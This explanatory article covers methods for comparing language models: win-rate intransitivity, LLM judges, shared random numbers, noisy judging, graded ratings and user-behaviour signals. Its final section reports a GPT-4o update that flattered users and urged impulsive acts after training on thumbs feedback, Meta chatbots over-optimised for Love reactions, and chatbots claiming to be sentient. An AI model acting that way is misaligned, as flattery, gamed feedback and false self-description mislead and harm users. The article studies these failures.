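Win rates can fail to fit a set of scores without forming a cycle. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set out three standard conditions for how consistent win rates are. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. What we can conclude then depends on how often A beats C:

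| A beats C | Condition |
|---|---|
| 78% | Bradley–Terry scores fit exactly |
| At least 70% | Strong stochastic transitivity |
| At least 60% | Moderate stochastic transitivity |
| At least 50% | Weak stochastic transitivity: the models can still be put in order |
| Less than 50% | None: the models form a cycle |

There is good evidence that people's votes depart slightly from an exact fit to one score per model, but little evidence of cycles. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analysed 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 32 models. Xing split the log odds of winning (the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses) into a part that one score per model can reproduce and a leftover part, which was 4.2% of the total. In simulations where one score per model was exactly right, the leftover averaged 2.5% by chance alone and was rarely as large as the real one (p = 0.008).

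Xing calls the leftover part cyclic, but it would also appear if A beat C 90% of the time instead of 78%, which is not a cycle. No single group of three models stood out as a cycle. The result also weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half wins. The votes came from many people and prompts, so even a real cycle might be unrelated to run-to-run variation.

Allowing for cycles also barely improves predictions of new votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes. A statistical model that can represent cycles reduced the prediction error by at most about 0.02% compared with Bradley–Terry scores, and it did worse than those scores on pairs of language models whose votes it had not seen.

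Failing to find a cycle doesn't prove that there isn't one, because there may be too few votes to detect it. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore reverses the usual test by assuming that no consistent order exists and checking whether the votes are strong enough to reject that assumption. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60% of votes, the test needs just over 100 votes per pair to confirm the order at the 5% level. At 55%, it needs about 420. The method requires the same number of votes on every pair, so an evaluator couldn't apply it directly to Arena's uneven data.

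Language models that act as judges produce cycles much more often. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models, both now very old, compare stored answers from AlpacaEval. For a given prompt and three models, GPT-4-Turbo's choices formed a cycle in 4–8% of cases, most often when the three models were similarly good, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's did in 21–23%. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much better than chance by this measure.

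These cycles come from the judge, not from run-to-run variation in the answers, because each model had only one stored answer per prompt. Part of the cause was the judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position, and cycles were more common on prompts where this happened. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even on prompts where swapping the order of the answers never changed its preference.

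Most of this inconsistency disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over prompts. They found no cycle in the overall win rates among 20 models once GPT-4-Turbo had judged each pair of answers in both orders. The win rates still didn't fit a single set of scores exactly. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have had the same win rate against Claude, but it won 72% of the time. Small deviations like this can change a ranking based on one fixed opponent. When the researchers used each of the 20 models in turn as the opponent, only 20% of models kept the same place in every ranking.

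A judge whose choices contain no cycles can still be unreliable. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge could invent a random order for each set of comparisons and stick to it. No set would contain a cycle, but each would give an unrelated ranking. They tested three language models on ranking people for homelessness services and emergency care. Llama's choices contained the fewest cycles, while Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run. Evaluators who use a model as a judge should therefore repeat the whole set of comparisons as well as count cycles.

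### Giving models the same random numbers

Evaluators can control some run-to-run variation by giving competing models the same random numbers for choosing their tokens, as Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) did in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. Two identical copies of a model then always write the same answer, so neither can beat the other by luck, as often happens when they use separate random numbers.

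Sharing random numbers doesn't change how often a model gives each answer. It changes only which of one model's answers the evaluator compares with which of the other's. Suppose each model can give either a good or a bad answer, and a random number between 0 and 1 decides which. Model 1 gives the good answer if the number is below 0.4, and model 3 gives it if the number is below 0.5:

| Result | Separate random numbers | Shared random number |
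|---|---|---|
| Both good | 20% | 40% |
| Only model 1 good | 20% | 0% |
| Only model 3 good | 30% | 10% |
| Both bad | 30% | 50% |

Either way, model 1 gives a good answer 40% of the time and model 3 gives one 50% of the time. Their mean scores are unchanged, but model 3's outright wins fall from 30% to 10%, and model 1's fall from 20% to zero.

With only two models, the same one is ahead either way. With three, the ranking can change. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts and rank the models by the average share of comparisons they win outright:

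| Model | Good answers, prompt 1 | Good answers, prompt 2 | Mean | Outright wins, separate numbers | Outright wins, shared numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 70.0% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 69.0% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model 3 ranks first and model 1 last when the models use separate random numbers, but model 1 ranks first when they share the same ones. More data wouldn't resolve the conflict, because these rankings come from exact long-run figures.

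The reversal depends on giving no credit for ties. Model 1 never fails on prompt 2, but its opponents rarely fail there either, so most of its good answers only earn ties. If we count a tie as half a win, the conflict disappears. Let pA and pB be the chances that two models give a good answer. With separate random numbers,

> wins − losses = pA × (1 − pB) − pB × (1 − pA) = pA − pB

With shared numbers, the better model wins in pA − pB of cases and never loses, so wins minus losses is again pA − pB. A win rate with half credit for ties equals ½ + ½ × (wins − losses), so it is the same with or without shared numbers. Model 1 gets 50.4%, model 3 gets 50.0% and model 2 gets 49.6%, the same order as their means.

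This works because there are only two levels of quality, so every win is by the same amount. It doesn't work in general. Suppose shared random numbers made X, Y and Z from the earlier example give their worst, middle and best answers at the same time. X's 2, 4 and 9 would then be compared with Y's 1, 6 and 8 in that order, and X would win two times in three instead of five in nine. Y would beat Z just as often, and so would Z beat X. The means are still equal and there are no ties to share out, but the cycle is stronger than before.

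Corvelo Benz and colleagues also tested the effect on real answers. They used six small Llama models: versions with roughly 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three compressed copies of the largest, which store its parameters less precisely. Each model answered 500 questions ten times, with a different random seed (a number that fixes all the random choices) each time. GPT-4o judged every pair and could declare a tie. The table shows each model's average share of outright wins against the other five:

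| Model | Separate random numbers | Shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 38.6% | 36.7% |
| 8B, 8-bit copy | 38.3% | 35.6% |
| 8B, 4-bit copy | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| 8B, 4-bit copy (AWQ method) | 33.1% | 31.6% |
| 3B | 28.3% | 27.9% |
| 1B | 16.6% | 16.5% |

With separate random numbers, the original 8B model and its 8-bit copy were too close to tell apart and shared first place. With shared random numbers, the gap between them grew from 0.4 to 1.1 points, and the original alone ranked first. Ties between the two models rose by 24%.

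This is a much smaller change than in the three-model example, since no model overtook another. All six models are also closely related, and sharing random numbers has the most effect on models like that. The table omits half credit for ties, so it doesn't show whether the usual win rate would have changed.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that using separate random numbers to generate each model's answers can make a model's lead look more genuine than it is. But neither the win rate from separate random numbers nor the one from shared random numbers is clearly the true one. A user who picks a model receives only that model's answer and doesn't care what another model would have answered with the same random numbers. The difference between the mean values of two models' answers doesn't depend on how the evaluator pairs them, which is an argument for using it here.

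Sharing random numbers between two models is still useful for estimating the difference between their scores. If the models tend to succeed and fail together, much of the random variation cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. On tests with known answers, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same precision. The method requires control over how each model picks its tokens, and in its current form the models must use the same set of tokens. A public voting site therefore couldn't easily adopt it for models from competing companies.

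Related models may share some of their successes and failures without any help. If two models' perceived values vary by the same amount and follow a normal distribution, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* gives the win rate as

> P(A beats B) = Φ(gap / (s × √(2 × (1 − r))))

Here the gap is the difference between the two models' mean values, s is the standard deviation of each model's perceived value, and r is the correlation between the two models' perceived values. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With a gap of 1 and s = 1, A wins 76% of the time if r = 0 and 84% if r = 0.5.

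This could explain why Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive Arena votes, when their results against the same other models implied only 60.3%. Or voters who see two similar answers may focus on the few details that differ. In either case, a higher win rate between two versions of one model doesn't necessarily mean a larger improvement.

### When the judge is noisy

Run-to-run variation is a real difference in what users receive. Judges' errors are not, but they also change win rates. Suppose every answer from model A is worth exactly 1 point more than every answer from model B, and the judge misjudges each answer by a random amount. If these errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the formula above applies with r = 0 and s as the size of the judge's error:

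| Judge's error per answer | A's win rate | Expected difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 76% | 1 |
| 3 | 59% | 1 |

A's advantage is the same in every row. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in an average rating, so the expected difference stays at 1. They don't cancel out in a win rate. A wins almost every comparison when the judge is accurate, so errors can only reduce its number of wins.

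An evaluator needs nine times as many ratings to estimate the difference between answers equally well when the error in each rating is 3 instead of 1. A larger error also shrinks the expected difference near the ends of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, the judge has to report anything above 7 as a 7 and anything below 1 as a 1. If the answers are worth 6 and 5, the expected difference is then about 0.93 with an error of 1 and about 0.62 with an error of 3.

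Evaluators therefore shouldn't compare win rates from different tasks as if they measured how much a model improved. Suppose a new model improves short factual answers by 1 point and long essays by 2 points, but the judge's error is 1 point for the factual answers and 3 points for the essays. The new model wins 76% of the factual comparisons and only 68% of the essay comparisons, although it improved the essays twice as much.

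The noise can also differ between judges. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true size of every difference. For a difference of one step, the fitted curves imply that the least sensitive person chose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. The experiment shows how much a win rate can depend on who is judging, although judging angles is very different from judging essays.

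An even split is also ambiguous. Xing notes that two answers may split the votes evenly because they are about equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that judges rarely notice. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on choice theory, calls this second source of randomness "comparison difficulty" and treats it as separate from the difference in value. More votes from the same judges would only confirm the even split.

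Noise in judging can also correct a ranking, just as less reliable voting can when users want different things. In the example at the start of this section, a perfect judge prefers A's answers 60% of the time. If the judge misjudges each answer by about 1 point, A's win rate falls to 46%, and B correctly ranks ahead. Noisier judging is not better in general, since the noise could just as easily hide a real improvement.

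Evaluators can distinguish variation in the judging from variation in the models' answers by repeating a comparison in two ways. If they show judges the same two answers again, any change in the result comes from the judging. If they generate new answers from the same prompt, a change can also come from the models. Suppose model A's answers are better than its rival's by 1 point on average, and both the value of each model's answers and the judge's error on each answer have a standard deviation of 1. A single judge will then prefer A's answer 69% of the time. Taking the majority vote of many judges on each pair would raise this towards 76%, but no higher, because A gives the worse answer in 24% of pairs.

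## How can evaluators measure strength of preference as well as direction?

Evaluators can learn how strongly someone prefers an answer by asking what the improvement is worth in money or by repeating the same vote. They can also let people say that an answer is "much better", or track whether users come back.

### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Cohere used graded comparisons to evaluate Command A in 2025. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers in random order, scores each answer from 1 to 5, and can label common failures. The annotator then chooses "A is much better", "A is slightly better", "tie", "B is slightly better" or "B is much better". A full comparison uses 800 prompts and about 65 annotators.

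Cohere counts slight and strong preferences alike in its published win rates. It also calculated win rates using all five grades, which ranked the models in the same order. It kept the grades because they make annotators more confident in their choices.

Using the grades can change the order only if one model's wins tend to be stronger than the other's. Suppose 100 comparisons produce 10 ties and these preferences:

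| | A preferred | B preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 25 | 5 |
| Slightly better | 15 | 45 |

Suppose raters compare models A and B 100 times and mark each preference as slight or strong. A wins 45 comparisons, 20 of them strongly, and B wins 55, all slightly. A's win rate is 45%, but if a slight preference counts for 1 point and a strong one for 2, A leads by 65 points to 55. A leads whenever a strong preference counts for more than 1.5 slight ones. If the same share of each model's wins had been strong, no choice of weights would have changed the order.

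Cohere's result therefore suggests that the models it tested had wins of similar strength, or that the gaps between the models were too large for differences in strength to matter. It doesn't show that strength never matters. Most of the prompts came from the annotators, who didn't have to act on the answers, so little was at stake for them.

A five-grade scale also can't record very large differences. In the earlier example with three prompts, model A avoided a medical error worth 100 units and model B made two improvements worth 0.2 each. With 2 points for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better", the models would tie at 2 points each.

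The grades contain some information, since when people judged the same answers a second time, they reversed "much better" less often than "slightly better". But the evaluator has to decide how much more a strong preference counts. One way to estimate this is to use Cohere's separate scores. If answers rated "much better" score 2 points higher on average than the answers they were preferred to, and those rated "slightly better" score 0.8 points higher, a strong preference could count for 2.5 slight ones. This assumes that equal steps on the five-point scale represent equal differences in value.

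### Scoring several answers together

A finer scale lets people express more than two strengths of preference. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 models. Participants typed a prompt, then rated up to four answers from different models by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" for each one. The researchers recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number from participants so that they wouldn't base later scores on it. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model.

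When one person scores four answers, the scores give the order of all six pairs and the size of each gap. They also show whether all four answers were good or all four were poor, which a ranking can't. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is more demanding than choosing, adds noise, and makes it harder to compare scores across people.

Kirk and colleagues could estimate some of the noise in ratings because two models sometimes gave the same person identical answers. In 44 such cases, the person's two scores differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1. When different people rated the same answer to the same prompt, the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 35.4 points. The first figure may understate the noise because people could see that the answers were identical, and the second includes real differences in taste. Still, a 20-point gap means much more when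 both scores come from one person. They suggest treating gaps smaller than 5 to 10 points as ties.

They also ranked the models by several methods, including mean score, average win rate and Elo ratings. The Kendall correlations between the rankings were 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means exactly the same order. The 21 models form 210 pairs, so two rankings with a correlation of 0.8 disagree about the order of 21 pairs. Most of the differences were in the middle of the table. Standardising each person's scores before averaging them made practically no difference to the ranking.

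This is good evidence that mean ratings and win rates often lead to similar rankings. But the 21 models ranged from very weak ones to GPT-4 Turbo, and large gaps are easy to detect with either method. The researchers also asked the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, and many of the conversations were about values or controversial topics. The two rankings might differ more on a set of tax and medical questions, where a few answers could have far more at stake than the rest.

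The slider also doesn't make scores comparable between people. If someone gives every model a low score, they may be a harsh rater, or the models may serve them badly. Kirk and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Reference answers with fixed scores

Evaluators can give judges a common point of comparison by using an anchor, a reference answer with a fixed score. In magnitude estimation, for example, the anchor might have a score of 100. A judge then gives 200 to an answer that seems twice as good and 50 to one that seems half as good.

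Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, combined this with side-by-side evaluation. In their method, rank-based magnitude estimation, a judge sees the competing texts together and gives each one a number, which both ranks the texts and records the gaps between them. The researchers tested it on short texts that three systems had written from structured data, with three online workers judging each text. The table shows how well the workers agreed, measured by the intraclass correlation:

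| Question | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The workers answered each question in a separate task. When they answered all three in one task, agreement on overall quality fell to between 0.02 and 0.22, depending on the method. Asking one question at a time therefore helped at least as much as changing the scale.

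RankME's advantage more likely comes from giving raters a reference and showing them the texts together than from its continuous scale. In the *Baby Bear* study of product reviews, Han and colleagues found the same agreement, 0.74, for a slider and a seven-point scale, and only 0.64 when raters clicked on a blank line.

When Novikova and colleagues reduced the RankME scores to wins, losses and ties, discarding the sizes of the gaps, they got the same rankings. They compared only three systems, but the result suggests that RankME can make judgments more reliable even when the evaluator needs only their direction.

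Other studies also favour magnitude estimation. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) found that, with anchors, it gave more reliable ratings of chatbot replies than a Likert scale or best-worst scaling. *How do you feel?* (2023) found that people agreed more about the value of a hate speech detector's decisions when they used magnitude estimation than when they used a 100-level scale, although the two methods ordered the decisions almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. RankME can also handle larger comparisons. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) used it to compare 20 systems and a baseline by showing workers five texts at a time.

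Magnitude estimation assumes that "twice as good" has a clear meaning, which it doesn't if an answer can be worse than no answer, as dangerous medical advice is. Because the scale has no upper limit, researchers often take logarithms or medians to stop a few huge numbers from dominating, and this can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A's answers score 50 and 200, and model B's both score 110. A has the higher average, 125 to 110. But averaging the logarithms and converting back gives A 100, so B ranks higher.

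A single anchor can correct for a rater's offset but not for how widely they spread their scores. Two anchors can correct for both:

> corrected score = (score − score for low anchor) / (score for high anchor − score for low anchor)

Suppose Ana and Ben, the two raters from earlier, both rate a low anchor that saves no time and a high anchor that saves 20 minutes. Ana gives these a 5 and a 7, and Ben gives them a 1 and a 5. Ana then rates one new answer 6, and Ben rates a different one 3. Both corrected scores are 0.5, so each new answer saves about 10 minutes.

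The correction assumes that everyone values each anchor equally. If the high anchor is a detailed explanation of some code, a beginner may find it far more useful than an expert does, and the correction would hide that difference. Errors in rating the anchors also carry over to every corrected score. If Ana happened to give the high anchor a 6 instead of a 7, her corrected score for the new answer would double to 1.

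### Choosing between lotteries

An evaluator can also measure strength by asking how much risk someone would accept. Suppose a user could get a useless travel plan, a usable one or an excellent one. The evaluator asks whether they would rather have the usable plan for certain or a gamble between the excellent plan and the useless one. The evaluator then changes the odds until the user has no preference.

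If the user accepts up to a 20% risk of the useless plan, the usable plan is worth as much to them as an 80% chance of the excellent one. On a scale where the useless plan is worth 0 and the excellent plan is worth 1,

> value of usable plan = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

For this user, going from a useless plan to a usable one is therefore worth four times as much as going from a usable plan to an excellent one. Suppose model A writes an excellent plan 75% of the time and a useless one otherwise, while model B always writes a usable one. A wins 75% of comparisons, but its plans have a mean value of 0.75, compared with 0.8 for B's.

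Lotteries can also distinguish between Nadia and Omar, who cast the same votes but had opposite priorities. Nadia cared ten times as much about the tax question as about the poem, so she would be indifferent between a certain improvement to the poem and a 10% chance of the improvement to the tax answer. Omar would choose the poem. An evaluator could tell from this one question that they need different models.

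This assumes people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, and they often don't. If Nadia treats a 5% chance as if it were 10%, she will be indifferent at 5%, and the evaluator will conclude that she values the tax improvement twenty times as much as the poem, when she actually values it ten times as much. Many people also give up a lot to avoid any risk, which would make the usable travel plan look more valuable than it is.

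The questions also take time, because finding the point of indifference to within about 3 percentage points requires five choices, each halving the remaining range. Health researchers have long used similar questions to value medical outcomes, but how well they work for chatbot answers is largely untested.

### What users do afterwards

Answers to questions about imaginary gambles or prices may not predict what people do. Companies can also observe whether users press a thumbs-up button, return, switch to a competitor or pay.

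Few users leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who do may be unusual. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) studied two tools that find and summarise scientific papers. Users rated fewer than 2% of the tools' reports, and clicks on links to papers were a better predictor of whether users would return than these ratings were. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed thumbs ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude, notes that these users are self-selected and that the conversations they rate may differ from typical ones.

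The feedback still contains some information about later use. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied whether new users of Meta's chatbot were still active 8 to 14 days later. Users whose share of thumbs-up feedback on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 5% higher odds of staying. The same increase in "Love" reactions, a heart that users can add to a message, was associated with 8% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down feedback with 7% lower odds. These differences are small. If 40% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 42%. The researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but happier users may differ in other ways.

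Other studies also show weak links between what people express and what they do. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), the average sentiment of developers' messages to a coding assistant correlated at only 0.15 with whether they used it again. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), a study of an assistant for recipes and do-it-yourself tasks, no single behaviour correlated strongly with users' ratings. Users who completed their task gave the highest ratings, averaging 4.17 out of 5.

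That study also had three outside annotators rate the conversations from the user's perspective. When the researchers divided the ratings into positive and negative, the annotators agreed with one another 80% of the time but with the users only 61%. Outside raters can therefore agree with one another while often misjudging the user's opinion.

Experiments give clearer evidence because the company assigns users to models at random. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) compared a chatbot with a version trained on signals from users' behaviour, with about 6,700 users in each group. After seven days, retention was 2.6 percentage points higher for the new version. Its users also expressed appreciation about 40% more often, but they spent no more time in conversation. An evaluator who measured only time would have seen no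 improvement, and more time isn't necessarily better, since a good answer can end a conversation quickly.

People can also stay with a product out of habit. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 chatbot users, mostly from technology-focused online communities. People whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. Of the 170 who gave complete information about the products they used, 82% used at least two. A user can therefore return to one chatbot every day but take their most important questions to another.

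Payment shows that a product is worth at least its price to the buyer. If someone pays $20 a month for a chatbot, it may be worth $21 to them or $200. A company can learn more by offering different prices to randomly chosen users and seeing how many subscribe at each. But this measures the value of the whole product, including its interface and usage limits. To measure the value of a better model, the company would have to vary the model as well as the price.

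### When users reward the wrong thing

Feedback from real users can also favour answers that are bad for them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in training. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't report how much each change contributed to the sycophancy.

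OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users. The company began a full rollback on April 28.

A finer rating scale might not have helped. OpenAI's user tests covered side-by-side preferences and usage as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the problem wasn't limited to one kind of feedback. If users enjoy flattery, they may call a flattering answer "much better" or give it a 95 on a slider. These methods measure how strongly people prefer an answer at the time, which can differ from how much it benefits them.

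Meta's experiment with Love reactions shows more directly how training on a useful signal can make it less reliable. Han, Chen and colleagues built a program to predict these reactions. Across ten versions of the chatbot that developers hadn't trained to earn Love reactions, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in reactions. The researchers then trained two new versions to score well on the predictions, one more aggressively than the other. Love reactions rose by 9.7% and 28%, but both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and the more aggressively trained one lost more helpfulness. Training too hard for Love reactions also led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

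OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that feels good at first and turns out badly. But continued use isn't proof of value either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also lasted over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Some of these users exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months, so counting messages or return visits would place them among the most satisfied customers.
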